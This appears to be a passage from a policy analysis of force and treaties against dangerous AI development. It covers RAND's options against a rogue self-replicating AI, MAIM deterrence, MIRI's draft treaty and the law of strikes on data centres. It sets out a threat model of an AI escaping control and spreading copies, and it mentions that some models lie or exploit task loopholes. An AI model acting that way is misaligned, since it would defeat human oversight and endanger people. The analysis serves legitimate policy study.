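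Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last-resort responses to an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, has spread around the world or soon will, and can function without human maintainers. Vermeer considered only options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. The paper excluded strikes on power or computing infrastructure because an initial look suggested they would be difficult to scale up globally.

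One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimates that strong pulses over an area the size of the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The plan would work only if four conditions held. The pulses would have to disable the equipment the AI depends on, although ordinary buildings provide some shielding and nobody can measure the real effect without trying it. The United States would need enough suitable weapons. The damage would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. And other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold if the effect had to be global.

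The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer judges that physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. Disabling the systems that direct traffic might be feasible, but it would depend on many organisations, some of them abroad. A capable AI might also find ways around the disruption. Even a successful shutdown would leave existing copies running, and people would have to track them down without the internet.

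The third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Some programs could spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while others could find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A program restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and a less restricted one might itself become dangerous. The defenders could run their programs on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. A government that had already destroyed the data centres would not have this advantage.

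Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore paramount. The analysis is preliminary and covers a handful of options against a system that does not yet exist. Regardless of those details, an attacker has to reach nearly all copies of the system, and measures broad enough to do that also disable much of what people need to survive and respond.

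### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

Supporters of strikes on data centres sometimes cite attacks on nuclear programmes as a precedent. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor under construction near Baghdad. Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered and dismantled after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq never built a bomb. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed one or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get it, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material.

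Sabotage at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, has had similarly mixed results. Malicious software that researchers identified in 2010, and generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand of the site's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and kept enriching. After an explosion in 2020, it announced that it would build a new centrifuge hall inside the nearby mountains, and after further sabotage in 2021, it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

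In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one, at Isfahan. Estimates of how long the strikes delayed the nuclear programme varied widely. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's early assessment was "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, while President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Israel believed the delay was several years, according to The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran's nuclear program back by months* (2025).

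Some of this disagreement came from people answering different questions. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the think tank CSIS, distinguishes the time Iran would need to rebuild its programme from the time it would need to obtain one weapon. The second can be much shorter, because a single weapon does not require the whole programme. Similarly, an AI company that lost nine tenths of its chips might need three years to rebuild its data centres but, with g at 6, could train the dangerous model on the remaining chips after 1.3 years.

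A second war began in February 2026. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Arab News, 2026) reports that in May US intelligence still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, unchanged from its estimate the previous summer. American forces had largely avoided nuclear targets in the new war, so the unchanged estimate is weak evidence of what further bombing of those sites could achieve. Some evidence does support the strikes, since a diplomatic source told AFP in June that satellite images had shown no activity at key nuclear sites since the war began (Space War, *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*).

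Iran's most important nuclear material probably survived the strikes. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at Isfahan. With further enrichment, that would be enough for nine or ten weapons. Most of Iran's stock is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment if they could reach them.

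Iran had buried important facilities years before the strikes, so the strikes did not literally drive the programme underground. They gained the attackers time, but inspectors lost access afterwards, which made it much harder for the attackers to see what Iran was doing. Reuters reports that by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, just before the bombing, and diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the IAEA as saying it "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

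An attack on AI infrastructure would have some advantages over the attacks in these cases. Iran makes its own centrifuges, while nearly every AI developer depends on the same few chip factories, so lost chips would be harder to replace. A large data centre is also difficult to hide because it uses so much electricity.

The disadvantages are probably greater. A bomb of a given design always needs the same amount of enriched uranium, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so even a crippled project gets closer each year. Model weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied. If the IAEA is unsure where 440 kilograms of uranium have gone, a government that bombed a data centre would have little hope of accounting for every copy of a terabyte of weights.

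### When a delay is worth having

A delay of a year or two could still be very valuable if researchers used it to solve a safety problem, governments to negotiate a ban, or hospitals and power companies to strengthen their defences. Suppose that training a dangerous model now would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that each extra year of preparation would lower this by one percentage point. An attack that delayed training by 1.3 years would then reduce the chance by 1.3 percentage points, an enormous benefit if the catastrophe is human extinction.

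The delay helps only if people use the time well, and an attack could make that harder. If developers responded as Iran did, by shutting out inspectors, outsiders would know less about the next model than about the one the attack delayed. Destroying chips could also slow safety research, which needs them for experiments. And if an attack started a war, which is a serious objection in itself, governments might fund the victim's AI programme more generously than before.

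An attacker could strike again to try to extend the delay, but the targets would keep shrinking. If g is 6, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 2,800 in two years and fewer than 500 in three. Thousands of ordinary facilities could house a cluster of that size, and intelligence agencies would have to find the right one each time.

The delay would last longest if a ban were already in place, and Yudkowsky has explained his proposal in those terms. Barnett's plan similarly includes limits on research that makes training more efficient, tracking of new chips, and a credible threat of consequences for violators, including military force in extreme cases. If such limits brought g down to 1.5, destroying 90% of a violator's compute would set it back by 5.7 years. Most of that delay would come from the limits on research and chips, since the same attack without them would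 cause a delay of about 1.3 years at g = 6.

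## Armed attack and sabotage: last resort, authority and harm to bystanders

An attack that would cause a useful delay may still be illegal or wrong. The law and ethics of war set several conditions on the use of force, and attacks on AI infrastructure are most likely to violate three of them: last resort, legitimate authority and the limit on harm to civilians.

Last resort means that a government may use force only when peaceful measures have failed or clearly would fail. It has to try only the alternatives that have a reasonable chance of working in the time left. For AI, these include negotiation, inspections, export controls and sanctions.

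Legitimate authority concerns who may decide to use force. The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself or an ally against an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept preventive force against a threat that may mature only later. Training a model, even a reckless one, is not an armed attack. A government that bombed a foreign data centre to stop a training run would therefore probably break international law unless the Security Council had authorised it, and the United States and China can each veto such authorisation.

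Harm to civilians is excessive when it is out of proportion to what the attacker can expect to gain. In an attack on a data centre, the people at risk include its staff, its neighbours and everyone who relies on the services it hosts.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, try to turn such conditions into treaty law. Their draft, from MIRI, would halt work towards superintelligence worldwide but leave existing systems in use. Article XII deals with anyone who breaks the halt.

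Under the treaty, any member state may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence, or is about to. These actions can include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Non-members can be targets, including countries that have left the treaty.

Scher and colleagues regard this threat as central to the treaty. Some governments might be tempted to cheat because they wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them, and sanctions might not stop them, just as sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Most treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Stating it lets potential violators know what to expect and allows the treaty to include rules against abuse.

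Under the draft, an attacking state must publish a statement identifying what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would review each action and could call for sanctions against a state that acted unnecessarily or disproportionately.

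States must also try milder measures first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could cover almost every case, because the draft justifies pre-emptive force by the speed of the threat. The treaty's deadlines suggest a narrower reading. A member accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, and it must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the council calls for an inspection. A large training run takes weeks or months, so inspectors would usually have time to arrive before it finished. A true emergency would be closer to a case where a developer was about to release a finished model.

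The provisions on authority are weaker. The council must agree by consensus before anyone inspects a site, but a member state can bomb one without asking the council. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. Requiring them to wait, except in a true emergency, would be safer.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft treaty relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but most lawyers would not accept that a training run triggers that right. Members would at least have agreed that their own territory could be struck, but a treaty cannot create obligations for countries that have not given that consent by joining.

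Article XII directs states to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war is stricter because it prohibits an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians, even when the mission cannot succeed without it. Article XII separately requires actions to be "necessary and proportionate", which may prohibit such attacks too, depending on who interprets it. Members also promise not to retaliate against an action that follows the rules, but the government that was attacked would be among those judging whether the action did.

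Scher and colleagues cite precedents that include the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use such force, but not that they use it lawfully or on good evidence. After Desert Fox, inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

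### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Other advocates think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace even without a treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side holds back because the other could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead disable a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, and the threat of this is supposed to discourage the rival from trying.

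In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of deterrence by arguing that no state could trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against it. They conclude that governments would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, and that a doctrine could make this less dangerous by establishing warnings, graduated steps and ways for states to check on one another.

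The argument depends on one state pulling far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt this will happen because capabilities have so far advanced without sudden jumps, rivals could steal a leading model's weights, and countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems do AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion. The RAND analyst Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give anyone total dominance. Nobody can settle this yet. Mazarr acknowledges that a government may attack merely because it believes its rival is about to become unbeatable.

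MAIM also assumes that states can see what their rivals are doing. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could hide it in dispersed or underground facilities. Outsiders who know where a project is may still not know how capable its models are. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a recognisable red line and that, by most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness: American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit.

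The comparison with cyberattacks is not very reassuring. A state that shuts down another country's power grid knows that it has attacked someone. But a company that lets AI do a little more of its research each month may never notice that it has crossed a line. METR and an outside analyst already disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably find that even harder to judge.

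There is better evidence that AI projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading developers use data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the chips depend on fragile supply chains. Mazarr counters that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that owners can rebuild or move their training elsewhere. Both sides may be right, because disabling one giant cluster for some months is much easier than permanently preventing a superpower from finishing its project. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to gain some years in which states can agree on verifiable limits, but unless the rival backed down, gaining those years would probably take repeated attacks.

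Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a scenario in which states strike both data centres and the energy infrastructure needed for AI training. A power station that supplies a data centre may also supply hospitals and homes.

The weakest premise is that a threatened state will either back down or absorb an attack without escalating. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it destroyed, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Wildeford and Delaney add that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff.

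Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less provocative methods. If it also refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This reply defends MAIM only as a way to slow a race and reveal intentions. In the worst case, where the rival does not back down, the outcome still depends on an escalation that nobody can predict.

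MAIM also doesn't solve the problem of authority, since each state would judge its own case without even the later review that Article XII provides. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, and that norms will shift as governments understand the danger. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may shift, but a state that attacked before they did would look like the aggressor.

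Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and proposes almost the opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also monitor China's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen its infrastructure and society against AI-related harm. This would include concealing, dispersing and hardening its data centres so that a first strike would achieve little. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Concealment could also obstruct a later treaty, because inspectors can check a few known sites more easily than many hidden ones. Mazarr's plan may not work, but a government that attacked without trying anything like it would struggle to show that force was its last resort.

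### When a preventive attack looks worthwhile

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be worse off if it waits. Whether its leaders find such a war attractive depends on how likely and how harmful a rival's dominance would be, the chance that an attack would prevent it, the losses from the resulting war, and the peaceful options that remain.

As a simplified example of how these factors interact, suppose that a rival's dominance would mean a loss of 100 and a war would mean a loss of 30. The leaders think there is a 70% chance that the rival's project will lead to dominance and a 50% chance that an attack would stop it.

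expected loss from doing nothing = 0.7 × 100 = 70

expected loss from attacking = 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 + 30 = 65

The attack looks slightly better. If the leaders put the chance of dominance at 50% instead of 70%, the loss becomes 50 from waiting and 55 from attacking, so waiting looks better. They would rarely have good enough intelligence about a foreign AI project to tell 50% from 70%, so a decision about war could depend on a guess.

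Time pressure makes this worse. If the rival disperses its chips, the chance that an attack would succeed might fall from 50% to 40%. The expected loss from attacking would then rise to 72, more than the loss from doing nothing. Leaders who expect this have a reason to attack now, before they know more.

A peaceful agreement that halved the original danger would reduce the expected loss to 35, far below either 65 or 70. Leaders who compare an attack only with doing nothing can therefore persuade themselves to start a war that is not a last resort.

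### The dispute over the CNAS report

Strikes on Chinese data centres became a public controversy in September 2026, after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official. The report examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks, could affect competition between the United States and China.

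Press accounts differed on what Stokes had proposed. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed a call for bombing to him, while Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that he had asked the United States to prepare for the possibility.

The report's executive summary recommends a scenario exercise on the timing and form of a possible American intervention against Chinese AGI efforts, diplomatic channels to China, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. It does not recommend strikes. The body of the report discusses more drastic options. According to Wilkins, Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.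 Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, a French account, quotes Stokes as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

Stokes went further at an online event in early September. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a critical Chinese-language summary of a *South China Morning Post* story, reports that he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. It also says that his report lists preventive strikes, before China has AGI, among the options. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them.

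These accounts suggest that Stokes wanted the government to plan for strikes but did not urge it to carry them out. That distinction may matter less in Beijing, where officials could take public planning as a reason to hide or defend their data centres. Wilkins wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but CNAS explicitly makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will emerge and only examines what would follow if it did. The report also concludes that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for a preventive war over it.

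### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

By then Iran had already attacked commercial data centres, though not to stop the development of AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with hundreds of drones and missiles against targets in neighbouring countries. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes the damage to three facilities of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two of them, both in the United Arab Emirates, causing a devastating fire and power outages. The firefighting did further damage. Soon afterwards a drone damaged the third, in Bahrain, reportedly by hitting something nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the data centre.

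People in the Emirates lost access to many applications that ran on Amazon's cloud, including banking and food delivery apps. Amazon urged customers to back up their data in other regions. The data centres in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March.

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had launched the attacks to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. That purpose would not make the strikes lawful, because an attacker has to establish such a role before striking. No public evidence shows that any armed force was using these three facilities. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but American rules generally keep government data inside the United States or on military bases. Just Security considers any military use of the Gulf centres more likely to have involved running AI systems close to the fighting than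 storing data.

Under the law of war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. A centre that runs an army's AI systems could qualify, but one that once trained a military model and has no current or planned military use would not. The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat the building as civilian if its status is in doubt.

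Data centres are hard to classify because one building can serve an army, a bank and a hospital at once. Lawyers generally agree that military use can make the whole building a lawful target, but they disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts when judging if the harm is excessive. The United States and Israel do not count it, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part of the building separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it, and expects an attacker to use a narrower method where feasible, such as cutting off the military user without destroying the building.

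Both approaches count indirect physical harm that the attacker could foresee. If a strike disabled a medical service and patients died, those deaths would count. Inconvenience does not, so the loss of banking apps in Dubai would matter legally only if it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a system's functions counts when nobody suffers physical harm. Attackers will often struggle to foresee indirect harm because outsiders seldom know which services a particular data centre hosts. Just Security reaches no firm conclusion about the strikes because too little information is public.

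A strike meant to stop superintelligence would probably come under the same rules, since attacking another country's territory starts an armed conflict. The rules suit that purpose badly because they require attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which means hindering the enemy's operations or improving one's own. A data centre training a dangerous model for purely commercial use contributes nothing to military action, so it would be a civilian object, however great the danger to humanity. A government would have a stronger legal argument for striking if the other country's army planned to use the model.

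The Iranian strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja on one point, since drones were enough to disable large data centres. But the strikes also show that much of the harm can fall on people with no connection to the dispute. A company with data centres on several continents can move work elsewhere, while customers near a damaged centre may lose services for days.

Governments can reduce this danger by keeping military and civilian computing apart. South Korea, for example, has a dedicated defence data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 left civilian services unaffected. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also recommends that governments decide which AI systems belong in which countries before investments become too costly to reverse.

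### Private sabotage

Individuals and small groups might also attack AI companies, but leading advocates of treaty-backed force oppose this. Article XII authorises only states to act, and the draft treaty gives people a protected way to report violations. Yudkowsky also rejects private violence, partly because the other data centres would keep running. Even the developer attacked would be delayed only slightly. If the compute needed for a model falls sixfold a year, destroying 1% of a developer's compute would set the developer back by about two days.

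People who plan such attacks can badly misjudge their effects. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia and thought this would disable about 70% of the internet. His motive was unrelated to AI. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Private sabotage also fails the other tests. Nobody has authorised the saboteurs, and nobody can review their evidence or order them to stop. In a democracy they can still campaign, report wrongdoing or go to court, so violence is hardly a last resort. An attack could kill technicians or guards, make companies more secretive, and make it easier for governments to treat peaceful critics as a security threat.

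The argument that waiting for permission is fatal, because extinction is near and governments will never act, justifies an attack only if the attacker is right about the danger, the timing, the effect of the attack and everyone's response to it. A mistake about any one of these could mean killing people for nothing, or making the danger worse.

### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning actors can each, acting alone, do something that affects everyone. The decision then falls to whoever views the action most favourably, and that actor is also the most likely to be overestimating its value.

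Suppose ten groups are each considering an unjustified attack, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one attacks is about 40%. With fifty groups, it would be about 92%. These figures assume the groups err independently. If they all relied on the same misleading evidence, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of an attack would be closer to 5%.

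The curse also applies to governments, because MAIM and Article XII both let a single state act on its own judgement. Suppose ten states have the means to attack, and each has an 80% chance of recognising a justified attack as justified. Requiring some of them to agree beforehand changes the odds as follows.

| States that must agree | Chance that an unjustified attack goes ahead | Chance that a justified attack goes ahead |
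|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Any two of ten | 9% | Almost 100% |
| Any six of ten | About 3 in a million | 97% |
| Both members of a two-state council | 0.25% | 64% |

Requiring one other state to agree would prevent more than three quarters of the mistaken attacks and almost none of the justified ones. Requiring both members of a two-state council to agree would prevent nearly all the mistaken attacks but block about a third of the justified ones. Real governments would do worse than these figures suggest, because they share intelligence, put pressure on their allies and vote in their own interest. A council member would almost certainly veto an attack on its own project.

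People cannot always hold a formal vote, especially when they do not know of one another. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which each actor gives weight to what others in the same position have decided. If a group is alone in favouring an attack, and others with similar aims and information have held back, it has good reason to suspect that it is mistaken.

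## A halt to development that leaves existing systems in use

A halt that left existing AI models in use could last much longer than the delay caused by an attack, because it would bind every developer at once and slow the improvements in methods that help a damaged project catch up. If governments could agree on a halt and enforce it, destroying data centres would fail the necessity test.

The MIRI draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, is a detailed plan for halting AI development while leaving existing systems in use. Article XII allows force against violators as a last resort.

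### What the draft treaty would stop

The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from an international technical body, which would monitor them and allow only methods on its approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could still refine models from before the treaty, using at most 10²³ operations per run.

The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took roughly four and five times as much compute as it allows. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

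Anyone who connected more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip made by Nvidia), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. It is there to make illegal training on hidden chips impractically slow. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives

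time to reach the ceiling = 10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

But the same chips would pass 10²² operations in about two weeks, so the limit protects the outright ban much better than it protects the rule that medium-sized runs need approval.

The treaty would also restrict research into better AI methods, because otherwise a training run of the same size would produce a more capable model each year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about 2.6 years. The treaty would encourage exceptions for specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

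The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and agreement among experts that the alignment methods work.

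Tightening the limits would be easier than relaxing them. The head of the technical body could tighten them immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. Any lasting change would need the support of the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. Either government could therefore keep the halt in place even if the evidence for it weakened.

### Why the treaty would keep existing chips

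Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan that would decommission AI chips and the factories that make them. Under that plan, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. If the chips remain, it could start a large training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they expect that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty will be enough, and because the chips also run the AI that people already use.

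The value of the extra decade depends on how quickly other governments could respond. Suppose an illegal training run takes three months. If other governments could detect and stop it within six weeks, decommissioning the chips would add little. If they needed six months, only decommissioning would give them enough time.

Decommissioning could pass the strict EU version of the necessity test, since keeping the chips might not be equally effective. The choice would then depend on balancing the gain in safety against the loss of useful services. Keeping the chips looks better if inspections are fast and existing models are safe to run, because decommissioning would add little safety.

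The second condition may not hold for long. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training. That would be more invasive, because officials would need to know how people were using their chips. Barnett thinks existing models have not reached this point, but METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that they are getting closer to it. A halt that came after that point would also have to restrict existing systems, and would lose much of its advantage over destruction.

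### The case that milder measures would fail

Scher and colleagues agree that a ban is usually a poor way to manage a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable and think no milder measure would remove the danger.

They reject licensing because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligent system. Users can still get round the safeguards on current models, and some models lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that alignment is unsolved. But a regulator could refuse every application to build superintelligence until someone showed how to align it, while approving safer projects one at a time. This licensing system would stop the same dangerous projects as the treaty and might stop fewer harmless ones.

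Another option is to continue development for now and pause when the danger is closer. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so developers might train it before anyone knew to stop. By then more chips would have spread around the world, and some might be in secret government facilities. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it does not show that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit.

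Better defences are another alternative, but some technologies may permanently favour attackers. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually win, AI might be able to attack power grids and hospitals before engineers had secured them. Temporary dangers like this justify a halt long enough to secure those systems. Only permanent dangers could justify a halt of decades on these grounds. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that there will be at least one, but they do not estimate how many.

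Some AI companies hope that AI itself will solve alignment, which would make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues concede that this could work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they doubt it will, because any AI capable of solving alignment may already be dangerous. They also accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer to plan for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and they argue that leaders could end it early. The vetoes on the Executive Council would make that harder.

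A milder proposal would slow development without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies move computing power from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, research's share of computing power falls from 66% to 20%. Companies would log what they used their chips for, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

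As a rough estimate from the model of research progress that Tadepalli uses, progress would continue at about 58% of its former speed with the same staff and total compute. The compute needed for a given ability would fall roughly threefold each year instead of sixfold. The halt might be enough if the aim is to give researchers and governments somewhat more time, and the treaty would then go further than needed. But the halt would be far less effective than the treaty at preventing superintelligence for decades.

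### Political obstacles and surveillance

Any halt has to cover nearly every country to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might reach the same level in a couple of years.

In 2025 neither of the two largest powers was worried enough to agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Countries that joined would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out could face sanctions and export controls. If both powers joined, this pressure might bring in most other countries. Until then, a country that halted development on its own could lose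 its lead in AI while delaying the danger only briefly.

The treaty would also require extensive surveillance. Besides tracking chips, governments would interview researchers and gather intelligence on them to check that they were not working on prohibited topics. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the current path is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

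Preventing this concentration of power is a reason to prefer the treaty to an unregulated race. But a licensing system that refused to approve superintelligence would also prevent it, and might not require interviews with researchers. A better argument for the treaty is that restricting research reduces the need for other surveillance. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

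### Compute as a measure of danger

The treaty relies on compute because officials can measure it before a model exists, but compute is a poor guide to what the finished model will be able to do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them.

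The figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Under the proposal, each developer would promise not to cross certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be tied partly to pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better.

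Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but also a lower index score, 137 compared with 149. Companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores came from different test settings, so comparisons between companies are rough. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

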